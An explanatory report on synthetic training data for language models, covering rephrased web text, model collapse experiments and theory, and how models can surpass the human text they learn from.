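Microsoft's Phi models were the first serious attempt to pretrain on synthetic textbooks. Phi-1, from 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, rivalling models ten times its size. Tramel counts about 7 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks in Phi-1's training data, but that total includes filtered web pages, so the true figure is lower. In 2024, Phi-4 used about 400 billion synthetic tokens. Generating all the training text from scratch was hard to extend much further because nobody can list every topic a model should know, and later Phi models were trained on more web text again.

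Rephrasing avoids that problem because the web already covers the topics. Rephrasing accounts for most of the growth since then. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, an open-weight model. About 6.5 trillion of them are rephrased web text.

| Model or dataset | Year | Synthetic text | Source |
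|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 2023 | At most 7 billion tokens | Tramel |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | About 400 billion | Tramel |
| Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA dataset | 2024 | 1.9 trillion out of 6.3 trillion | Tramel |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | Over 8 trillion, for a 17-trillion-token run | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | About 10 trillion out of 22 trillion | *K2-Horizon* |

The K2-Horizon figure seems to cover only the mixture's reasoning, instruction and document-based categories. The web category also includes rephrased pages from NVIDIA's public datasets, so machines probably wrote more than half of the corpus. A model's token count therefore no longer shows how much human text its developers used, and training sets can keep growing after the use of new human text levels off.

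Developers rephrase human text partly because good text is scarce. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion unique ones. Strict filtering made the developers repeat their most valuable text too often, so they filtered less strictly and rephrased more.

The main difficulty at this scale is that the outputs are too similar. When K2-Horizon's developers had a model invent 259 million programming tasks, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!" To vary the tasks, they gave each request a random combination of concept, difficulty, setting and other attributes. They left most of the results unchecked, reasoning that a long solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of useful tokens.

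### How much synthetic text to use

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) made the broadest controlled comparison in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model rephrased some of those pages as clear, well-organised prose and others as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters on topics taken from the crawl. The researchers measured each model's loss on human-written English text, excluding code and mathematics.

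Rephrased text alone was no better than the original web text. Models trained on one part rephrased text and two parts web text did much better, and on large datasets they reached the same loss with a fifth to a tenth as much training. Textbook-style text was less useful, and models trained only on it had clearly higher loss than models trained on web text. A mixture with one-third textbook-style text began to outperform plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds remained worse.

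Kang and colleagues then trained about 400 more models to find the best share of each kind of synthetic text. For rephrased prose, it was about 30% at every scale they tried. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the best share of rephrased prose. Their fitted curves also suggest that high synthetic shares harm large models more than small ones.

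Frontier developers would probably see a speed-up of less than five to ten times, because that figure comes from a comparison with unfiltered web text. Rewriting a messy page as clear prose has some of the same benefits as filtering, which these developers already do heavily.

Niklaus and colleagues used a stronger baseline and found that a higher share of rephrased text worked best. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and scored them on 12 benchmarks. Rephrased text helped at every share from 10% to 90%, and scores peaked at 60% to 80%.

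Roberts and colleagues suggest that these findings disagree because the best share of rewritten text depends on what the developer measures. They trained models with rewrite fractions from 0 to 100% and fitted a scaling law that includes the compute used for rewriting. For predicting general text, the best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²², close to Kang and colleagues' figure. For question answering, the law predicts it will eventually level off at 77%, within Niklaus and colleagues' range. For mathematics and code, it reached 100%.

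They tested the law by training a 22-billion-parameter model with 10²² operations, 33 times as many as in the largest run used to fit it. The model's loss was within 1.1% of the prediction, and a 32% share beat the three others they tried at that size (0%, 50% and 100%). In bits per byte, a form of loss that can be compared across tokenizers, the model scored 0.983, against 1.061 for an identical model trained only on natural text. This result contradicts an earlier study's projection that paraphrasing would stop helping above 7 billion parameters.

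### Why restating a fact helps

A faithful rewrite adds no facts to the original, but a model can still learn more from it. One reason is that a model is less likely to memorise the wording when it varies and only the facts stay the same. Tramel describes a test by the Chinese developer of Kimi K2 in which training once on ten rephrasings worked at least as well as training ten times on one. In another experiment he cites, researchers turned source documents into varied study materials, such as timelines and mnemonics. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these materials recalled rare facts as well as a Llama model 50 times its size.

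Rewriting also removes menus, advertisements and badly written passages, which would otherwise use up some of a model's capacity. *It's All Training* (2026) cites research in which training on seven parts junk to one part useful text cut a model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20.

The form of the rewrite also matters a great deal, so cleaner text can't be the whole explanation. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia gave an average score of 13.1, slightly below the 13.8 of the best collection of web pages. Rewriting them as questions and answers gave 14.6, and as mathematics problems 15.3. People usually use and test language models by asking questions, so a model trained on facts in that form can more easily produce them when asked.

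Some of the improvement on benchmarks may therefore come from practice with the format. When Niklaus and colleagues trained on pages rewritten as tables, each with a question and answer, scores rose by 18.7 points on a reading test with questions about a passage. On a test of common sense, the same data led to a score of 7.7, compared with 9.3 for web text. Mixing natural text back in restored much of what rewriting had lost.

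### Learning from a stronger model

Synthetic text can also carry knowledge from the model that wrote it. This is called distillation, and a developer can easily mistake its benefits for those of rephrasing. For K2-Horizon's corpus, two models, one from OpenAI and one from Alibaba, wrote step-by-step solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems. A model trained on those solutions learns methods that the problems don't contain.

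The mathematics and code results in Roberts and colleagues' first experiment look like distillation too. Training only on rewrites cut loss from 1.33 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 1.04 to 0.53 on code. The rewriter had trained on specialised mathematics and code collections, while the new model's natural text came from general educational web pages.

*It's All Training* describes an extreme case in which developers used 58,698 Wikipedia articles to produce almost 80 billion tokens, about 1,000 for every token of the source passages. Their 600-million-parameter model scored 11 to 17 points higher than models of the same size trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational PDFs, though it lagged behind other small models on tests of broad web knowledge. Answers and reasoning from a frontier model had helped train the programs that generated the corpus, so better use of Wikipedia can't account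 for the whole gain. The dataset scored 10.0 in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, well below the best web text.

Beyond a modest size, larger rewriters mostly don't produce better training data, which suggests that rephrasing doesn't work mainly by distillation. Kang and colleagues found that a rewriter with 8 billion parameters was better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, found that the gains began to level off between 3 and 8 billion parameters. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, a rewriter with 1 billion parameters was usually enough, even for training a model with 6.2 billion.

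Roberts and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the stronger model almost entirely. They took 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a rewriter on them, and had it rewrite the same text for a new model of equal size. The only outside help was 1,000 documents that GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, had rewritten to teach the rewriter the task. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, a mixture of original and rewritten text gave lower loss than the best run that only repeated the originals. The best share of rewrites grew with the computing budget, from 13% to 71% for the largest model.

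This experiment is the closest to a frontier company's situation. A company with the strongest model can't distil from a better one, but it can still rephrase human text. Its competitors can do both, which helps them catch up but doesn't produce a model better than the strongest one.

### How far the human stock stretches

Rephrasing partly answers the quantity version of the objection. If Kang and colleagues' speed-up of five to ten times carried over fully to frontier training, it would postpone the data wall by 1.8 to 2.6 years at the historical rate of growth in demand. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the effective stock already accounts for filtering and repetition. Roberts and colleagues also found that rewriting helped less when they started from a different collection of filtered web text.

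Rephrasing could also recover text that developers now throw away. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewritten low-quality pages, and the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can use only 10% to 40% of web text. If rewriting made all the rest equally useful, the stock would be 2.5 to 10 times larger and last 1 to 2.6 years longer. That is an upper limit, because the rewritten pages worked well only alongside good natural text. When they were mixed with low-quality originals instead, the score was 9.6.

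Developers also cannot keep multiplying the stock of text by rewriting the same pages. Roberts and colleagues cite a study in which the benefit of synthetic mathematics text generated from web documents levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. Later models used for rewriting may also learn from earlier rewrites, which risks model collapse.

The ceiling version of the objection is harder to answer with rewritten text. Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 collections, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, so the rewriter's ability was not a hard limit. But two-thirds of the model's training data was human text, and the rewrites restated more human text. To get training data better than anything in the human stock, a developer needs some way to select the best of what a model writes.

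## Model collapse in experiments and theory

When developers train each new model on text written by the previous one, errors can build up. The resulting loss of quality and variety is called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

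### Refitting a normal distribution

The simplest example of model collapse uses numbers rather than text. Suppose the original data are *n* numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The model consists only of an estimated mean and an estimated variance. A developer fits these to the data, draws *n* new numbers from the fitted curve, discards the old ones, fits the model to the new numbers, and repeats.

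Maximum likelihood, the principle behind pretraining, chooses the model that makes the data most probable. For a normal distribution this gives the sample mean *x̄* and the average squared distance from it:

*s*² = (1/*n*) × Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)².

On average this estimate is too small, because *x̄* comes from the same samples and so lies closer to them than the true mean does. More precisely,

Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² = Σ(*xᵢ* − *μ*)² − *n*(*x̄* − *μ*)².

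The first sum on the right averages *nσ*². The last term averages *σ*², because the mean of *n* samples has variance *σ*²/*n*. The estimate therefore averages (*n* − 1)/*n* times the true variance. The next round starts from the smaller variance and shrinks it by the same factor, so after *t* rounds the expected variance is

[(*n* − 1)/*n*]^*t* × *σ*².

With 100 samples per round, the variance falls by 1% a round on average. It halves in 69 rounds and is below 1% of its original value after 500.

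Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, as statisticians often do, keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves 75% of the original. The variance shrinks toward zero in nearly every run, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average constant.

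Rare cases disappear first. If the variance halves and the mean stays the same, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean become about half as common. Values more than three original standard deviations away drop from one in 370 draws to about one in 45,000.

The same thing happens with separate items, such as facts. If a fact makes up one in a thousand statements and the developer samples a thousand, the sample has a 37% chance of missing it. A model fitted exactly to a sample without the fact gives it zero probability, so no later generation can recover it. Shumailov and colleagues showed that, with samples of a fixed size, this process ends with models that produce only a single item.

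The speed of collapse depends heavily on the sample size. With a million samples per round, the expected variance would take about 690,000 rounds to halve. If the developer started with 100 samples and doubled the number each round, the expected variance would fall by only about 2% in total, however long the process ran. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that the sample size must grow faster to prevent collapse when the fitting method is biased. A large corpus protects rare facts less, because they may appear in only a handful of its documents.

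Language models also have sources of error that this example leaves out. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution, just as a single bell curve cannot match data with two humps. Training may also fail to find the best parameters. Shumailov and colleagues expect these errors to compound over generations too.

### Models trained on their own output

Shumailov and colleagues ran their language model experiments on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token block of the collection, had it write the next 64 tokens, and fine-tuned the next generation of the model on the results. Each generated dataset was the same size as the original. The paper includes sample outputs up to the ninth generation.

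When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28, an increase of 0.34 in loss. When they kept a random 10% of the articles in each generation, the models got only slightly worse. Perplexity before fine-tuning was 115, so the collapsing models still retained about four fifths of the reduction in loss from fine-tuning. The paper also gives 34 as the average perplexity after fine-tuning on real text, and doesn't explain why this differs from 20.

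The samples look worse than you would expect from those numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model produced muddled but relevant remarks on architecture. The ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition didn't help and roughly doubled perplexity.

The models increasingly wrote sentences to which the original model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. The shift towards likely sentences was probably due in part to beam search, which the researchers used to generate the datasets. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so each dataset favoured common phrasing from the start.

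Alemohammad and colleagues varied this preference deliberately in image models. They call the resulting decline Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, by analogy with mad cow disease. They trained face generators and models of handwritten digits in three kinds of loop:

- In a fully synthetic loop, each new model trains only on images from earlier models.
- In a synthetic augmentation loop, it trains on those images plus the same fixed set of real ones.
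- In a fresh data loop, it trains on generated images plus new real ones each time.

In the fully synthetic loop, faint cross-hatching on the generated faces became more obvious with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. When the researchers favoured typical, good-looking outputs, the digits stayed legible but variety fell faster, until the model produced essentially one version of each digit. People who publish only the best of several AI images introduce the same kind of bias.

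Fixed real data slowed the decline, but Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that it only delays the inevitable. Enough fresh real data prevented the decline. In the fresh data loop, quality settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data and on the sampling bias, but not on how good the first model was. In simulations with normal distributions, a modest amount of synthetic data could help, but it did harm once the ratio of synthetic to real data passed a threshold. That threshold fell as the amount of real data grew, so a developer with a lot of human data would have less to gain from synthetic data.

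A little fresh data also prevents the variance from collapsing in the normal-distribution example. If 10 of the 100 samples in each round are new draws from the original distribution, repeating the calculation above gives an expected variance that settles at 95% of its original value instead of falling to zero. With one fresh sample a round, it settles at 66%. With 100 fresh samples in a round of 10,000, the share is still 1% but the variance settles above 99%, so the number of fresh samples matters much more here than their share.

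### Replacing data and accumulating it

In the experiments with the worst results, each generation's text *replaces* the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that data on the web *accumulate* instead, with new machine-written pages joining the old human ones. To compare replacement with accumulation, they trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size for training the next.

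| Model | Loss after training on the original stories | Fourth generation, accumulating | Fourth generation, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2 design, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2 design, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2 design, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

With replacement, the smallest model's loss reached 2.91 by the tenth generation. When the researchers made the models stick more closely to their most probable words, it reached 9.85. With accumulation, loss fell slightly in every case. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment were themselves synthetic.)

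The accumulating models also trained for longer, so the fall in loss doesn't mean that the synthetic stories contained much of value. In another run, on a fifth of the stories, repeating the original stories helped more than adding synthetic ones. One pass gave a loss of 2.56. Adding three generations of synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28, but making three passes over the original stories lowered it to 1.99.

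Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference between the two regimes with linear regression. In their set-up, each example is a list of *d* numbers and a label, which equals a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise of variance *σ*². The first model estimates the true weights, *w*, from *T* examples. Because of the noise, its estimate is *w* + *e*₁, where *e*₁ is a small error. That model then labels *T* examples, with new noise, to train the next model.

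With replacement, the second model sees only those labels and arrives at *w* + *e*₁ + *e*₂, the third at *w* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃, and so on. The errors are independent and equally large on average, so after *g* generations the expected squared error is *g* times that of the first model:

*σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *g*.

With accumulation, the second model trains on two equal batches. The original batch points to *w* + *e*₁ and the generated one to *w* + *e*₁ + *e*₂, so the model settles halfway between them, at *w* + *e*₁ + *e*₂/2. The third model arrives at *w* + *e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/3. Each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, so its noise counts for less. Squaring the errors gives

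*σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*g*²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation. The larger training set accounts for only part of this difference. If the developer discards the old data but generates enough new examples to match the accumulated total, the error after 100 generations is 5.2 times the first model's and still growing slowly.

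So accumulation keeps the error bounded but never reduces it below the first model's, because every later batch copies the mistake *e*₁ in full. Even a trillion examples generated this way would give a developer no information about *w* beyond what the first batch contained.

Accumulation also worked less well with images. In a test on photographs of faces, error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses largely disappeared from the generated pictures.

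### When a small synthetic share stops progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, also from linear regression. They studied a training set that grows without limit while a constant share of it, *p*, stays synthetic. In their set-up, real labels follow the weights *w*, while synthetic labels follow slightly different weights, *w* + *δ*.

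With only real data, the error would fall towards zero as the training set grew, but with the mixture, the model converges to *w* + *pδ*, and adding more of the same mixture doesn't change that. The remaining squared error is *p*² times what it would be with synthetic data alone. Any constant share of synthetic data, such as the 1% used as an example in the abstract, therefore leaves some error that scaling can't remove. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove it either, unless their weight shrinks almost to zero.

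The error floor depends strongly on the synthetic share of the data. At a 1% share, it is one ten-thousandth of the error from purely synthetic training, and at 50% it is a quarter. "Collapse" here means that extra data stop helping, which can happen even when a model is very good.

The result also depends on the difference *δ* staying fixed. If each new generator imitates people better than the last, *δ* shrinks and the floor falls with it. If developers discard wrong outputs, the remaining text may differ much less from human text, or differ in a useful way. Dohmatob and colleagues note that earlier papers had proposed such filtering but that nobody had rigorously studied how well it works.

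They also found that larger models generally suffer more from poor synthetic data. The theory predicts that once a model has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, making it larger still reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. Language models have far fewer parameters than training tokens, so if the theory carries over to them, making them bigger would not help. The researchers report that experiments with GPT-2 models on machine-written stories support the theory.

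### What counts as collapse

These papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they use "collapse" to mean different things. In the position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out that the same results can count as collapse for one researcher and not for another.

Whether the accumulating regression collapses depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse in their theory as error that grows without limit, so they find none. Alemohammad and colleagues define MAD as a growing distance from the real data, and the error grows with each generation, although the increases become tiny. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data improve the model, and here they don't. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, compare a model with one trained on the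 same amount of natural data. By that standard the collapse is severe, since a hundred batches of real examples would have reduced the error to less than a hundredth of the first model's.

Some of the disagreement is about evidence rather than terminology. In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues trained successive face-generating models on the original real photographs and a growing pool of generated ones. They interpret the results as a delayed decline in quality, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues think the decline levels off. The published comparison covers only about six generations, too few to settle the question.

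Dohmatob and colleagues' definition of model collapse matters most for the data wall. A developer who has run out of new human text can avoid getting worse by keeping the existing text in the training data. But the developer needs additional text that makes the next model better, and unfiltered synthetic data does not do that indefinitely in either regression.

### Code models and networks of models

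Filtering is the obvious remedy, and Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested several filters in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*. They trained each of four code models, with between 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on its own programs for five rounds. In each round, the model wrote solutions to a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those.

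Two filters used fixed rules. One accepted any program that compiled, and the other rejected programs that were very short or repetitive. Two more used the model's own scores. One kept the quarter of programs the model could predict best, and the other kept the quarter it scored highest when prompted to label them good or bad. The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a programming test, with the better filter of each type.

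| Model | Before | After five rounds, no filter | Best fixed rule | Best self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended far below its starting point, regardless of the filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model. They prove that if a model gives the same score to everything it tends to write, filtering by that score has no effect. They also report a case in which a model's scores for its own programs rose while fewer of the programs were correct.

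But their results don't favour the fixed rules. Self-assessment gave the best HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On a second test (MBPP+), StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no filter.

The likely explanation is that the fixed rules checked the wrong thing, since none of the main filters tested whether the answers were right. For Qwen2.5-Coder, requiring programs to compile raised the share of accepted programs that ran successfully from 33% to 90%, but a program can run without solving the problem. The researchers also didn't add any human-written code during the loop, so this counts as a replacement experiment.

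It is still unclear how much human data a loop needs when the total amount of training text stays constant. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from existing evidence that small fixed shares of real data don't stop collapse but enough human data does, and it aims to find a rigorous bound. The normal-distribution example suggests that the share alone is a poor guide, since 1% was far too little with 100 samples and ample with 10,000.

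In practice, models also learn from one another. Wu, Zhou and Su represent this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. Human data and models that no longer change are stable sources. A model is unstable if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source, for example because it trains only on its own output.

A proof covering linear regression and a broader class of statistical models shows that collapse depends on whether a model receives data from an unstable one. Direct access to a stable source isn't enough to prevent it. In one example, a model collapses even though it learns from a stable source, because it also learns from a model that trains only on its own output. But a model can learn entirely from other models without collapsing, as long as all of them learn from a stable source, either directly or through other models.

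### How closely the experiments match real training

Discarding the original data does the most damage in these experiments, and AI companies have no reason to do it. They can keep old copies of the web, and their training sets have usually grown. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models, whose training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. People are also still writing new text, even as the machine-written share of the web rises.

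Rephrasing also differs from a loop in which models write freely, because each rewrite starts from a human document. Kang and colleagues trained models on a mix of rephrased and natural text, and they present the resulting gains as evidence against extrapolating from the collapse papers to large-scale pretraining. Their models trained on synthetic text for a single generation.

The experiments were also much smaller than frontier training runs. The language models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained from scratch had at most 126 million parameters, and the code models were trained on only 5,000 programs per round. Nobody has published a ten-generation test with a frontier-sized model, which would be extremely expensive.

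Other conditions in the experiments are realistic. Some machine-written pages pass through filters into the training set unlabelled, and the synthetic share of some corpora is far above the 1% in Dohmatob and colleagues' example. Models and their users are also biased toward typical outputs, and this bias made variety disappear fastest in the image experiments.

Average loss can hide this narrowing, because rare material contributes little to it. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring variety directly. The method converts each of a model's outputs into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how widely the lists spread in different directions. The spread shrinks as the outputs become more alike. The method needs only a sample of outputs, so a developer could check a model before using it to write the next model's training data.

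## How a model can become better than the text it learned from

Even a perfect remedy for model collapse would only keep machine-written text as good and as varied as human text. It would not answer the ceiling version of the objection, which is that there is a limit to what a model can learn from human text, however much of it there is.

### Why imitation seems to set a ceiling

A model's pretraining loss is lowest when it gives every continuation exactly the probability with which people write it. Text sampled from such a model would contain people's insights and mistakes in the same proportions as the training data.

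Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this in *Transcendence* (2024). Suppose several experts contribute equally to a dataset and a model learns to reproduce it perfectly. The model's average score on any task is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. If three chess players find the best move in 30%, 40% and 50% of positions, the model finds it in 40%.

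Training on the model's own output seems to offer no escape, because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *X* be the truth about some subject, *D* the training data and *Z* the trained model. If the training procedure has no access to *X* except through *D*, then

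*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*).

In plain terms, processing data can't add information about the world that the data came from. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof, which counts the information in *D* and *Z* together in two different orders:

*I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *D*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *D* | *Z*).

The second term on the left is the information the model would add for someone who already had the data. It is zero, because the model depends only on the data and random numbers. The last term on the right can't be negative, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) can't exceed *I*(*X*; *D*).

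The same reasoning applies when a model writes its successor's training data. Suppose a model trained on conflicting accounts of a battle gives a 70% probability that it took place in 1422 and 30% that it took place in 1423. If the model writes a million sentences dating the battle, about 700,000 will give 1422, and a successor trained on them will end up with the same 70%. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to every self-training method in which the new data depend only on the current model and random noise.

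Both results are correct as mathematics. The replies dispute how far they apply to the ways developers actually train and use models.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether predicting all the text on the internet could require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it has. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right processes the product first, so to predict the primes it must factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying.

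Sutskever has pointed out that detective stories have the same asymmetry. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name in the last chapter has to work it out from the clues.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with data from very simple programs. One program took a row of 32 black or white cells and applied a fixed updating rule four times. The researchers hid some of the original cells and trained a language model to predict the result. The model learned to predict it as well as possible without that information, although the computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. In another test, a program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities, part of which the model couldn't see. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities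 from the symbols it had seen so far. The program itself never estimates probabilities, so the model had learned a skill that wasn't used to produce its data.

These are toy problems, and readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that limits on size and training data may keep real models from ever coming close to perfect prediction. One reader also argued that comparing the task of predicting text with the task of being human is confused, since predicting everything a person's eyes will see is just as open-ended. Yudkowsky replied that he was rebutting only the inference that a model can't become smarter than the text because it is learning to imitate that text.

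He is right about that inference. The training objective keeps rewarding improvement past human level, though perhaps not strongly. A murderer's name is only a few tokens in a long novel, so learning to solve the case barely reduces a model's average loss. A model that has learned a superhuman skill also won't necessarily display it. If it is continuing a student's essay, the best prediction includes the student's errors, so the developer needs some other way to bring out the skill.

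### Averaging out separate mistakes

Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that the model chooses each output with exactly the probability it learned, but developers can change these probabilities with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a chess model plays each move as often as it predicts a player in its data would. Near 0, it almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely.

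Suppose that in some position 40% of players choose the best move and 10% choose each of six bad moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it plays the best move almost every time, because no single bad move is as common. But if half the players chose the same bad move, lowering the temperature to near 0 would make the model play that move almost every time.

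Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only lists of moves and results, with no board, rules or player ratings. The researchers limited the data to players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. They outperformed the players in their training data only at low temperatures.

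The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Stronger players also chose more similar moves, so the model had less disagreement to average out. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, most of the benefit came from playing much better in a small number of positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

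Sampling at low temperature can also favor an expert's answer over the guesses of non-experts. If ten people answer a question with four options, and one is an expert while the other nine guess at random, the correct option gets (1 + 9 × 0.25)/10 = 32.5% of the answers on average, and each wrong option gets 22.5%. A model that learns these frequencies and picks the most likely answer will therefore be correct. Across many subjects with a different expert in each, the model would outperform every one of them overall. Real non-experts often share the same misconceptions, though, which can make a wrong answer the most common one.

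Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call these two effects skill denoising and skill selection and distinguish both from skill generalization. They used simulated experts with different areas of knowledge and found that several kinds of diversity in the training data helped a model surpass its sources.

So imitation doesn't limit a model to the level of the best individual. The chess results are much weaker evidence that a model can surpass what people can do collectively. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

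### What computation adds

The data processing inequality uses a measure of information that assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer learns nothing new from a proof if it already has the axioms, or from a number's factors if it already has the number. A proof or a table of factors can still be extremely useful to anyone with limited computing power.

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined a measure of information that accounts for the observer's computational limits. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this measure can increase through computation. Finzi and colleagues defined a related measure, epiplexity, as the amount of structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

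They also showed that how much a model can learn from generated data depends on the kind of computation that produced it. They applied three simple updating rules to rows of 64 cells for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the outcomes. The three programs were nearly identical and used the same amount of computing. With one rule, the models learned everything there was to learn almost at once. With another, the outcomes looked random and the models made no progress. With the third, the models kept improving as they trained.

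A model can therefore learn from its own reasoning without breaking the inequality, just as a mathematician can learn by working through a problem without new books. But reasoning can't supply facts that the model's existing knowledge doesn't imply, such as how patients respond to a new drug. AI research depends partly on facts that can be computed. The outcome of a training experiment follows from the code, the data and the random numbers, so a company can compute it on its own hardware, although this may be very expensive.

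Reasoning produces wrong conclusions as well as right ones. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that learning to reproduce its predecessor's output does not in itself make a model better, and that accidental changes may help, do harm or make no difference. Steady improvement requires a criterion for telling better from worse.

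### Keeping only what passes a check

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Anyone can multiply two primes to confirm a factorisation, and a computer can run a program against a set of tests. A developer can use this by having a model make many attempts, discarding those that fail the check, and training the next model on the rest.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 problems, and 20% of its attempts are correct. That produces 200 correct solutions and 800 wrong ones. An imperfect verifier accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones, so the developer keeps 180 correct and 80 wrong solutions to train the next model. About 69% of that training data is correct, compared with 20% of the first model's attempts.

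| Verifier | Right solutions kept | Wrong solutions kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Accepts 90% of right, 30% of wrong | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Accepts 90% of right, 10% of wrong | 180 | 80 | 69% |
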